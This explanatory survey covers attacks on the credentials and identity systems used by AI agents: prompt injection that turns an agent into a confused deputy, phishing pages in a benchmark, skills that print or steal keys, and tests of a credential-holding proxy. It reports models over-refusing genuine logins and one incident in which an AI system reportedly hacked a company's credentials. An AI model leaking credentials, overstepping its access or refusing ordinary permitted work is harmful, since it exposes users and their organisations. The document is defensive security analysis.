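# Threats to AI agent identity systems: credentials, proxies and identity servers

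## How AI agents obtain and use credentials, and where attackers can strike

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and takes actions through tools. An agent told to file an invoice might open a mailbox, read an attachment, look up the supplier and create a record in an accounting system. Each of those services has to identify the caller and determine what it may do, so the agent must present a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate. An identity server registers agents and issues or vouches for their credentials. An agent identity system consists of the identity server, the components that carry credentials and the services that accept them.

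Most of the technology for giving agents credentials comes from OAuth, a standard that predates agents and lets a user or organisation grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's first design had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains widely used login standards. MCP's developers have since settled on OAuth. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as one more running program and shows how to combine existing standards to authenticate and authorise it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version.

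### From the user's request to the accounting service

Suppose Dana, an employee, asks her company's agent to file an invoice that a supplier has emailed. The agent program sends the language model a context, which can include Dana's instruction, standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The model chooses a tool. The program calls that tool, adds the result to the context and repeats these steps until the task is complete.

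The context is the first part of storage that needs protection. The model uses all of it, and the model's provider may log it. It contains both Dana's instruction and the supplier's email as text, and nothing reliably marks the first as an order and the second as data. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model any access to credentials, because it cannot disclose a key that never enters its context.

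To reach the accounting system, the agent needs an access token, a credential that lets its holder call a particular service with stated permissions for a limited time. The agent sends Dana's browser to the identity server, where she logs in and approves the access. The identity server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for a token, authenticating itself with its own credential. Dana's password goes only to the identity server. That server stores the user accounts, the register of agents, and the private signing key it uses to sign tokens so that services accept them. The server's administrators control all of this, and the accounting service relies on those administrators for every token it accepts.

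Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short pieces of signed text that anyone holding them can usually decode and read. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, set out a common layout for them. In that layout, Dana's token might decode to this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example/",
  "sub": "dana-5512",
  "aud": "https://accounting.example/",
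  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.create",
  "iat": 1785240000,
  "exp": 1785240300,
  "jti": "a81f0c27"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the identity server that signed the token. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority it carries, and `client_id` is the agent using it. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The scope is the set of actions the token permits. This one allows the agent to create invoices, but not to pay them or read the ledger. The times of issue and expiry (`iat` and `exp`) are given in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so this token lasts five minutes. The last field is a serial number, which lets a service log its use of the token without logging the token itself. The token also carries a signature, and the signature check fails if anyone alters a field.

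The agent program could keep the token and send it directly, but many organisations instead use a proxy, a component that forwards requests and often adds the credential. The OpenID Foundation gave one reason in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026. Most model providers still required fixed keys for direct access, it said, so some companies ran gateways solely to keep those keys away from agents.

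In Dana's case, the agent's request to create the invoice contains no credential. The proxy looks up her token, attaches it and passes the request on. The proxy stores tokens for everyone who uses it. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new one to the accounting service, so whoever runs the proxy can read the traffic in both directions. The service can no longer identify the agent from the connection and depends on the proxy to attach the right token to each request.

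The service often has a proxy in front of it too. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, warns that if this proxy passes on whatever headers arrive from outside, an attacker can put an approved network address in one of them and bypass a check that relies on that header.

The accounting service now examines the token. Bertocci requires it to confirm the token's type, match the issuer exactly, check that the audience field names the service, verify the signature with the identity server's published keys and reject an expired token, with a few minutes' allowance for clock differences. The service then compares the token's scope with the requested action. The audience check is easy to leave out because everything appears to work without it, but then a token stolen from a minor tool also opens the accounting system. The current Model Context Protocol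 (MCP) specification (2026) requires MCP servers to make this check and warns that attackers can steal tokens from the client's storage and from a server's caches and logs.

The service can verify a signed token by itself, so it does not need to contact the identity server for each request. But it then does not learn when a token has been revoked, meaning invalidated before it expires. If a service instead asks the identity server about every token it receives, revocation takes effect immediately, but every request depends on the identity server being reachable.

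Once the checks pass, the service creates the invoice and sends back a result. The result goes into the model's context as more text.

### Whose authority, and for how long

Dana's token carried Dana's authority, but an agent that reconciles accounts every night has no user present to log in, so it authenticates with its own credential and gets a token in its own name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory personal draft by an Anthropic employee, gives an example in which the platform hosting the agent signs a statement whose subject is the agent's identifier. The statement is valid for five minutes, and the agent exchanges it at the identity server for an access token. A thief with Dana's token can do only what Dana is permitted to do and has approved, whereas a thief with the agent's token can do whatever an administrator allowed the agent to do, even if that exceeds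 any single employee's permissions.

Some organisations use neither arrangement and simply give the agent a person's login. The OpenID Foundation group ranks this as the most pressing threat in the field, ahead of any technical exploit. Its members report private equity firms whose assistants log in to email and document systems as one of the partners, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Every log then records the agent's actions as the human's, so an investigator cannot tell whether the person or the agent acted. South also distinguishes impersonation from delegated authority, where the agent remains identifiable as distinct from the user. The group's evidence is anecdotal. It shows that the practice exists in sensitive settings, but it names no firms and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

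Other agents use an API key, a fixed string that a service issues once and accepts until somebody cancels it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because such a key works for anyone who has it, conveys no identity, typically lasts a long time and is hard to replace. A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it, but an ordinary access token is still a bearer token, meaning that it works for whoever holds it. A service can prevent this by also requiring proof of possession, a check that the sender holds a matching private key.

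An expiry field offers little protection if the expiry date is months away. The example token that Bertocci prints lasts about 245 days. Members of the OpenID Foundation group have found production systems that keep four-month tokens in vaults for agents to use, which makes them effectively permanent keys. The group wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes. A thief can use a four-month token for roughly 35,000 times as long as a five-minute one.

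Even a five-minute token can cover many calls. The group notes that agents may make thousands of calls an hour, and at 3,000 an hour, an agent would make 250 before the token expired. The token's scope determines whether those calls can move money.

An identity server may also issue a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to log in again every few minutes, when the access token expires. The agent, or the proxy on its behalf, keeps the refresh token and presents it only to the identity server, which returns a new access token each time. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that thieves prefer refresh tokens because each one represents everything the user granted to that program, without restriction to one service. A thief can use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens for as long as the identity server honours it, whereas a stolen access token works only for its remaining minutes.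 As a partial safeguard, when the program has its own credential, the identity server must accept the refresh token only from that program, so the thief has to steal both.

The OpenID Foundation group also warns that agents can still hold valid refresh tokens after finishing a task. Carleton would forbid refresh tokens for agents acting on their own authority. To retire such an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, and its access ends when the last statement and token already issued expire.

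### What agents change

The steps so far depend little on the language model, and an ordinary expense app could follow them with the same tokens. But such an app acts on a button click or a form field, which leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. South contrasts this with a user who hands an agent a scanned invoice and a voice command. The agent has to work out what the user wants from material that may come partly from a stranger.

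An agent also chooses its actions as it goes. The developer of an expense app knows in advance which calls the app will make and can request permission for exactly those. An agent's calls aren't known until the model generates them, but permission has to be granted beforehand, so whoever grants it is tempted to allow too much. Asking the user to approve each action is a limited safeguard, since both South and the OpenID group expect people who face hundreds of requests to approve them by reflex.

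The number of services one agent can reach also matters. Anyone can send text to a mailbox, and text in an accounting system can trigger payments. Separate programs used to stand between the two, but an agent with access to both connects them, so an attacker's email could lead to a payment.

The OpenID Foundation group's list of threats follows from these differences. A malicious tool server can write its tool's description so that the model asks for credentials it should not need, or can behave well at first and change later. The group cites demonstrations in which the security firm Invariant Labs extracted private keys and configuration files from the desktop programs Claude Desktop and Cursor in this way. A malicious server can also ask the user or the model for a secret directly. The list also includes keys with more permissions than the task needs, secrets that the user cannot easily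 delete or replace, agents that pick the most powerful credential available, and agents on a user's own machine, where there is often no identity server to decide what a local tool may do.

According to the submission, the group has catalogued more than twenty ways to get at credentials. The submission's appendix lists twelve threats of all kinds, three of them under credential theft, and notes that the list is incomplete. The list also mixes attacks with conditions that make attacks worse, such as excessive permission, which does no harm until someone exploits it. Knowing what the attacker controls is more useful than the list for working out how far an incident can spread.

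### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker can control what the agent reads, hold a copied credential, control the proxy, or control the identity server. The attacker can also be an AI agent. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had reached several credentials used by its services (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

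| Attacker's position | What it allows | Limit from scope | Limit from lifetime | Accounts reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls what the agent reads | Steering the agent to misuse its access or reveal a secret it can read | Strong: the agent can do only what its credentials permit | Weak: the agent keeps getting fresh tokens | Those open to each agent that reads the text |
| Holds a copied credential | Calling the service directly, without the agent | Strong for a narrow token, weak for a broad key | Strong for a short-lived token, none for a permanent key | Often one; more if several users or agents share the credential |
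| Controls the proxy | Reading and changing traffic, using every stored credential | Weak: the permissions of all stored credentials add up | Weak until defenders remove the attacker | Everyone whose credentials the proxy handles |
| Controls the identity server or its signing key | Making valid tokens for any user | None: the attacker fills in the scope | None: the attacker fills in the expiry, until services reject the key | Potentially every account at every service that accepts the issuer |

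An attacker who controls only the text an agent reads needs no credential. If a line hidden in the supplier's email causes Dana's agent to file a false invoice, the accounting service receives a genuine token with the right audience, an adequate scope and three minutes left before it expires, so every check passes. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Lodderstedt and colleagues list five attackers in OAuth's threat model, who variously run malicious websites, control the network, read the messages of the login exchange or get hold of an access token, but none of them attacks by writing text that the client program follows as instructions. Narrow scope still helps, as does any rule that the proxy or the service applies to the request itself, such as a cap on the amount.

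The fields of a token are designed to limit what an attacker can do with a copied credential. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger sum. The audience field prevents the attacker from using that token at other services, the scope restricts the actions it allows, and the expiry limits how long it works. Proof of possession would make the copy useless unless the attacker also had the private key.

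Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that binding a token to a key fails once an attacker has both. An attacker inside the proxy may well have the key, because a proxy that attaches credentials may have to hold the keys that go with them. Keeping the key in a hardware module helps somewhat, because the attacker can use it while inside the proxy but cannot extract it. Splitting users among several proxies does more to limit the number of accounts exposed.

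An attacker who has the signing key can forge tokens with any scope and expiry instead of stealing them. Bertocci points out that one compromised key is enough even if the identity server publishes several and reserves some for other purposes, because a service cannot tell which key is meant for access tokens and has to accept them all. The attack is then limited only by which services and customers rely on the same issuer. Carleton would give each customer of an agent platform a separate issuer and forbid identity servers to merge the keys of different issuers, so that one customer's stolen key cannot be used to sign tokens for another's agents.

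## Credentials leaked by the agent itself: a phishing benchmark and a study of agent skills

An agent that can read a password can also give it away, so an attacker who controls only what the agent reads can sometimes obtain a copy. The agent might type the password into a fake login page, or it might run a tool that prints the password into the model's context and then reveal it in response to a later instruction. Two studies measured these failures. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models a mix of genuine and fake login pages. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do.

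Both studies concern agents that handle credentials themselves. Unlike Dana's agent, an agent that logs in as a person has that person's password. A password has no audience, scope or expiry to limit what a thief can do with it.

### Genuine and fake login pages

Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 services in eight categories, including banking, health and government. They gave each an official domain, a login page and synthetic account data, such as passwords, identity records, financial details and medical identifiers. All the pages ran in a local simulator. The model received each page's address, text and form fields, and had tools to open a page, submit a login and submit further forms. When processing an inbox, it could also reply to emails.

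A page counted as genuine only if it had the service's official hostname and a valid HTTPS connection, which is encrypted and backed by a certificate for that hostname. The attacker wrote the deceptive messages and ran the fake pages, but could not change the user's request or the stored account data. The attacker didn't need to tell the agent to ignore its instructions, because the fake login looked like the next step of the task.

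In the 512 scenarios of the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in to a named service. Half of the links are fake. In the 256 scenarios of the autonomous setting, the user gives the agent the whole set of accounts and asks it to sort an inbox, without asking it to log in anywhere. One message among unrelated emails leads to a login page, and half of these pages are fake.

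The recovery setting has 1,024 scenarios, 832 with a phishing email and 192 with a genuine one. Most of these phishing emails concern something that really needs doing, and the agent can find the real site's address in the account record or its domain in an older email. To succeed, the agent has to avoid the phishing link and log in at the real site.

Each fake differed from the genuine page in one of eight ways. The table shows the percentage of directed cases in which each of four models leaked something.

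| Cue | What gives the page away | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTTP | Right hostname, unencrypted connection | 90.6 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Wrong ending | Right name with another suffix, such as .invalid for .example | 43.8 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 75.0 |
| IP address | A bare numerical address in place of a domain | 34.4 | 6.2 | 37.5 | 93.8 |
| Service mismatch | Page and host belong to different services | 25.0 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 81.2 |
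| Misleading subdomain | Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 21.9 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 81.2 |
| Look-alike characters | A visually similar character in the domain | 15.6 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Misspelling | One character changed in the domain | 9.4 | 6.2 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| Certificate warning | A warning page before the login form | 9.4 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 81.2 |

The simulator logged every submission, and the researchers compared the submitted values with the stored data. They counted a run as a leak if any stored value reached an unauthorised page, even if the model had written that it was being cautious. On genuine pages, they counted a run as a false refusal if the agent submitted no form. That label is a little harsh, since it also covers an agent that stops to check with the user.

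Every model leaked credentials in both the directed and the autonomous settings. The rates below are percentages, and those for the first two settings are averages across four ways of wording the request and four kinds of security guidance.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
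| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 8.2 |

In the autonomous setting, where the user had not asked for a login, every model leaked data less often than in the directed setting but wrongly refused genuine pages more often. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the fake pages on which the agent withheld data and the genuine pages on which it submitted a form. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 leaked data in 31.2% of phishing cases and wrongly refused in 6.6% of genuine ones, so its balanced accuracy was (68.8 + 93.4) / 2 = 81.1%. In the autonomous setting it was 54.9%. An agent that never submitted anything would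 score 50%, so most of Opus's apparent gain in safety came from rarely submitting forms.

GPT-5.6-luna did worse than that in the autonomous setting with no security guidance. It leaked credentials on 43.8% of fake pages and submitted a form on only 12.5% of genuine ones, so the leak rate alone would not show how poorly it did.

### Why plain HTTP worked so well

In the directed setting, every model leaked account data at least 81% of the time when the page used plain HTTP on the correct hostname. This was the most effective cue for six of the seven models, while Llama leaked most often to bare IP addresses. Ahmed and colleagues found that models rarely check a destination unless prompted, and that when they do, they compare the hostname and ignore whether the address begins with http or https. The plain HTTP pages pass this check because their hostname is correct.

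Instructing the agent to compare domains doesn't prevent leaks to plain-HTTP phishing pages, because the domains match. With that instruction, Sonnet 5 still leaked credentials in 12.5% of directed phishing cases. That is exactly one in eight, as we would expect if it leaked them in every plain-HTTP case and in none of the cases with the other seven cues.

The figures for this cue depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.8 leaked credentials on 90.6% of plain-HTTP pages in the directed setting and 12.5% in the autonomous one. Ahmed and colleagues also report 51.6% for Opus, which is the average of the two settings. In their breakdown for Opus, plain HTTP was the only cue with any leaks in the autonomous setting.

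A page with the right hostname can still count as phishing if the connection is unencrypted, because anyone positioned on the network between the agent and the site can read the password or replace the page. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) point out in *HTTPS by default* that an attacker needs only one such connection and that software for hijacking them is readily available. These connections are rare on public sites, where HTTPS accounted for about 97% to over 99% of page loads, depending on the operating system.

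In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google's Chrome browser now asks all users by default for permission before it makes an insecure connection. The models in the benchmark got no such prompt, because the benchmark only changed the displayed address. The default that Thompson and colleagues planned also exempts private addresses such as company intranets, where a company's own agents may well work. A browsing tool that refused to send any password over HTTP would have prevented these leaks without relying on the model's judgement.

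### Which safeguards reduced both errors

Advice to act safely and use good judgement did little. In the directed setting, it lowered GPT-5-mini's leak rate only from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with the advice. Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare that domain with the one it encountered worked much better, reducing both leaks and false refusals for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. Opus's leaks fell from 46.9% to 12.0% and its false refusals from 18.8% to zero. Gemini's leaks fell from 64.1% to 25.0%, while its false refusals barely changed. Llama leaked somewhat less but refused three times as often.

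A tool that checked the address against the official domain reduced both errors for the two Claude and two GPT models. In the autonomous setting, the instruction to compare domains reduced both errors for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini. In the same setting, a rule that stored data could go only to the account's official domain reduced both errors for GPT-5.6-luna and Sonnet 5, but Gemini's false refusals rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

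These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the instructions. The conditions that worked best gave the agent or its tool the official domain, while the baseline and the general advice did not. A model might know a real bank's address from its training, but these services were fictional, so a model that wasn't given the domain could not know that a bank's real address ended in .example rather than .invalid. Part of the headline leak rate therefore measures missing information rather than poor judgement.

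The user's wording also mattered. When the user asked the agent to check a link first, every model leaked less in the directed setting, though GPT-5-mini's false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. With this cautious wording in the autonomous setting, the five commercial models each completed at most 4.2% of genuine tasks. More surprisingly, six of the seven models leaked less in the directed setting when the user was in a hurry than when the request was neutral, with almost no change in false refusals. Urgency is a familiar sign of phishing, so it may have made the models more cautious, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

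### Finding the real site after a phishing email

Recovery rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% across the 672 recovery scenarios that had a genuine task and a separate trusted route to complete it. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it leaked in 10.4% of cases and left 61.9% unfinished. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the account record contained the full address, and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an older email. It recovered more than half the time under urgent wording but never under cautious wording.

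Opus 4.8 neither leaked credentials nor recovered. Across a slightly larger set of 768 scenarios, it escalated the request 722 times and ignored it 46 times. Many users would be happy with a warning and no login. But Opus also submitted no form in 91.7% of the genuine controls, so whether the email was fake made little difference to whether it submitted a form.

Qwen3.5-9B sometimes both logged in at the real site and leaked data to the phishing page. It leaked the data first in 23 runs and logged in first in 12.

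The benchmark can't show how often deployed agents give away passwords. Half of its login pages in the first two settings were fake, which is unlikely to match anyone's real mail. The models read pages as text through a handful of tools, whereas a deployed agent may have a mail filter, browser warnings or a proxy that keeps the password from the model. The domains also had reserved endings such as .example, so a model could have noticed that it was in a test. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the absolute rates, and they suggest that checking the destination works better than urging the agent to be careful.

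### Skills that print their keys

A skill can leak a credential even if the agent never visits a fake website. A skill is a text file of instructions for the model, usually with scripts to carry them out. The agent program puts the text into the model's context, and the model runs the scripts, often on the user's own machine with all of the agent's access. That includes access to configuration files and to environment variables, which are named values that programs read and where developers often keep keys.

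On 12 February 2026, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for agent skills. They drew a random 10% sample, or 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. A keyword search eliminated 8,343 with no sign of credentials, and closer analysis of the text and code left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied mock credentials with unique markers so they could trace any leaks. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material it read, such as a web page. The tests flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers compared each flagged skill's stated purpose with its behavior and cleared 907, many of which had only sent a key to the service they were meant to use. That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 issues. The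 reviewers attributed the issues to carelessness in 437 skills and to malice in 83.

Debug logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) in the careless skills, and 59% of all issues when the malicious skills are included. Developers often print values to check whether a program works, and some forget to remove those lines. When an ordinary program is run by hand, the output goes to the developer's terminal, but an agent program adds it to the model's context like any other tool result, so the model can repeat a printed token.

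One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the more valuable refresh token. Someone who could influence the agent only had to ask it for the printed tokens. The researchers confirmed the leak with an instruction hidden in material the skill read. Hostile text can reach an agent's context in many ways. According to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), 17.7% of skills on ClawHub, another marketplace, fetch untrusted content from third parties.

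Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model sees it. This would protect users even if a skill's author never fixes it, but it can only catch credentials in a recognisable format.

It is less certain how common such leaks are. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a scan of a different registry of roughly 48,700 skills. The scan found 433 skills with signs of a credential near a print statement, but a check of all 433 found that only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed things like hostnames, file paths and masked previews. A sample from another group of flagged skills suggests about 70 more leaks. Together, these would make up about 0.2% of the registry, whereas Chen and colleagues found this kind of exposure in 2.1% of skills.

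Different methods probably explain part of that tenfold gap. The later study searched the code, so it could miss secrets that appear only when a skill runs. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, and also counted leaks that needed a hostile instruction. The registries may differ as well.

MCP servers have a similar weakness. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports a risk of leaking private information in 1,317 of 10,655 servers, or 12.4%, and names verbose logging as one route. The figure includes private information other than credentials, and it is based on code paths that could leak information rather than on leaks that happened.

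### Leaked keys that work at once and outlive the clean-up

In Chen and colleagues' sandbox tests, 466 of the 520 skills leaked a credential while running, and an attacker needed no special privileges to exploit it. They report this as 89.6% of leaked credentials being immediately exploitable, though the percentage is of skills. A skill has to load a usable credential to do its job, so any credential it prints or sends at that moment is usable too. The other 54 skills had keys written into their source code but did not leak them while running.

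The sandbox used mock credentials, so the 89.6% does not measure the share of real keys that would have worked. Some of these skills also did not leak reliably in ordinary use, although the researchers describe the leaks as happening during normal execution. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked the credential in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because they leaked it when the researchers planted a hostile instruction. For those skills, the attacker still needs a way to get text to the agent.

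Hardcoded keys, which are written directly into the code, accounted for another 249 issues in 107 skills. Anyone who downloads such a skill has the key. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, the notes developers attach to each change. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit, but the 72% figure isn't enough to show this because they don't give the equivalent share for skills without hardcoded keys.

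GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) compares code changes written with Claude Code to those written by people. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scanned changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Changes written with Claude Code contained up to 31 secrets per 1,000 in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people. For much of the year, Claude Code's changes were also about twice as long, so each had more room for a secret.

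The 83 malicious skills were designed to steal credentials. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. Searching only the instructions or only the code would miss many such problems, because 76.3% of the 520 cases involved both.

A machine with one such skill may hold many secrets. GitGuardian analysed data that malicious software packages had stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of these machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers, so they may not resemble a laptop running an agent.

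After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded keys. But people share skills largely through code repositories, and anyone can make an independent copy, called a fork, of a public repository. Forks keep a key even after the original developer deletes it, and the researchers found the same keys in more than 50 forks. To make every copy useless at once, the owner has to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

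Malicious code spreads the same way. After the maintainers banned the publisher of a harmful cryptocurrency-trading skill, a search by name found four remaining forks, but the same payload was in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

The study covers the skills offered on one marketplace and counts popular skills the same as ones nobody installed. It therefore doesn't show how many working agents were exposed, or whether anyone used the careless leaks to steal a real credential.

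### Fixed keys in MCP servers and configuration files

Revocation matters because many agent tools still depend on keys that don't expire by themselves. Skverer (2025) estimated how many in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a report for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. The company collected 5,205 public repositories and had a language model read the introductory file of each one. About 30% did not contain real MCP servers. Among those that did, 88% needed credentials. About 53% used static keys or tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model could not classify another 26.4%.

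Even if every unclassified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, so static keys would still be more common. The figures describe the credentials that published servers request, but not what organisations run. They date from October 2025, and the announcement also promoted a new Astrix tool for fetching keys from a vault.

Static keys often end up in configuration files, which tell an agent program how to start each MCP server. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. The number of working secrets may be higher, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret. Leaked secrets are a much older problem, and these files held under 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian counted on public GitHub that year.

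GitGuardian partly blames setup guides. Guides for popular servers tell users to put a key directly in the configuration file, and some examples for the PostgreSQL database include the username and password in the connection address. A user who follows such an example and then publishes the project also publishes the password.

A leak can affect far more than one user's account. GitGuardian detected more than 180 leaked secrets in the public workspaces of OpenClaw users soon after the personal agent, formerly called Moltbot, became popular in January 2026. One secret gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology firm's server cluster.

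Owners are slow to revoke such keys, partly because doing so may break several systems that use the same key. More than 64% of the secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

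## A proxy that holds the agent's credentials: tests of a vault

If a proxy holds an agent's credentials and adds them to each request, the agent never receives them, so it cannot leak them by typing a password into a fake page or running a skill that prints a token. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests one such product, Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product.

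### How the proxy adds the key

Suppose a company's support agent reads customer records from a service at crm.example. An administrator first sets up what Corvic calls a connector. It stores the service's address, the secret, where the secret goes in the request, and whether the connection is active. The agent receives only the connector's name.

To read a record, the agent's code sends a request with no credential in it:

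```http
GET /customers/4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example
```

The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the request passes through a proxy outside it. The proxy checks that the connection is active and that the request is going to the address on file. It then looks up the secret and adds a line:

```http
GET /customers/4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example
Authorization: Bearer KEY-ADDED-BY-PROXY
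```

The proxy forwards the request, with the key added, to the service and passes the reply back to the agent. If the agent sends a request to another address, the proxy doesn't add the key. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, uses a variant in which the sandbox contains a dummy value and the proxy replaces it with the real key.

An ordinary proxy cannot add a line to an HTTPS request, because the request passes through it encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run its coding agent, describes two solutions. The operator can make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, so that the proxy can decrypt, change and re-encrypt each request. Or the agent can call a tool that passes the request to a program outside the sandbox, and that program makes the authenticated call.

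Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The guide's hardened configuration removes the sandbox's network access, so traffic can leave only through the proxy. Anthropic warns that the agent can still send data to any domain the proxy allows. Hiding the key therefore does not protect the customer records that the agent uses it to read.

### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

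Kenney and colleagues divide credential theft from agents into five stages:

1. **Introduction:** someone puts a secret into a prompt, source file or tool configuration.
2. **Propagation:** conversation histories, logs, memory stores and generated code pick up copies.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection, a malicious tool or a plain model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution:** the token's permissions allow the resulting reads, writes or deletions.
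5. **Persistence:** a long-lived token keeps working outside the original agent and session.

A vault can eliminate the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the model's context can't be copied from it. But a vault alone cannot prevent the fourth stage, because an agent without the key can still send requests through the proxy, which uses the key.

The researchers set out four properties the vault should have. They specified the expected result of each probe before running two experiments from inside Corvic's Python sandbox on 27 September 2026.

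| Property | What should hold | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observability | The agent's code cannot read the credential | Environment variables, 12 common credential locations, the headers of a prepared request | No credential found |
| Origin binding | The vault adds the credential only for the configured address | One call to the right service, others to unrelated services | GitHub authenticated the call, and no credential reached the unrelated services |
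| No ambient identity | The sandbox has no cloud account of its own to fall back on | The internal addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds issue credentials | Both timed out after six seconds |
| Central lifecycle | Administrators manage the state of every connection in one place | No separate probe reported | None |

One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used a connection to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. As a positive control, the code requested the current user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential. The request succeeded, so the vault must have added one. The control was needed because a vault that never added credentials could also have passed every secrecy test.

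As negative controls, the team called echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. OpenAI's endpoint for listing models also rejected the sandbox's requests as unauthenticated, even while the GitHub connection was attached. All 16 scored probes gave the expected result.

The FRED connection failed because its settings put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers scored function separately from security, so this failure is not among the 16. They conclude that keeping secrets in one place does not ensure that each connection's settings are right. Here the agent only lost access to some economic data, but an administrator who entered the wrong destination could send a working key to the wrong server.

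The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence of secrecy. Because no authenticated call succeeded, the clean replies from the echo services do not show that the vault withheld a credential it could have used. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, but it included only two echo services and one unrelated service.

The team did not test what happens when an approved service redirects the request to another address. A proxy that followed the redirect with the key still attached would give the key away. Nor did it test an approved service under an attacker's control, which could simply record the key or return it to the agent in an error message. Also untested were:

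- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the server that a domain name leads to
- theft of refresh tokens
- the state that MCP sessions keep
- browser tools

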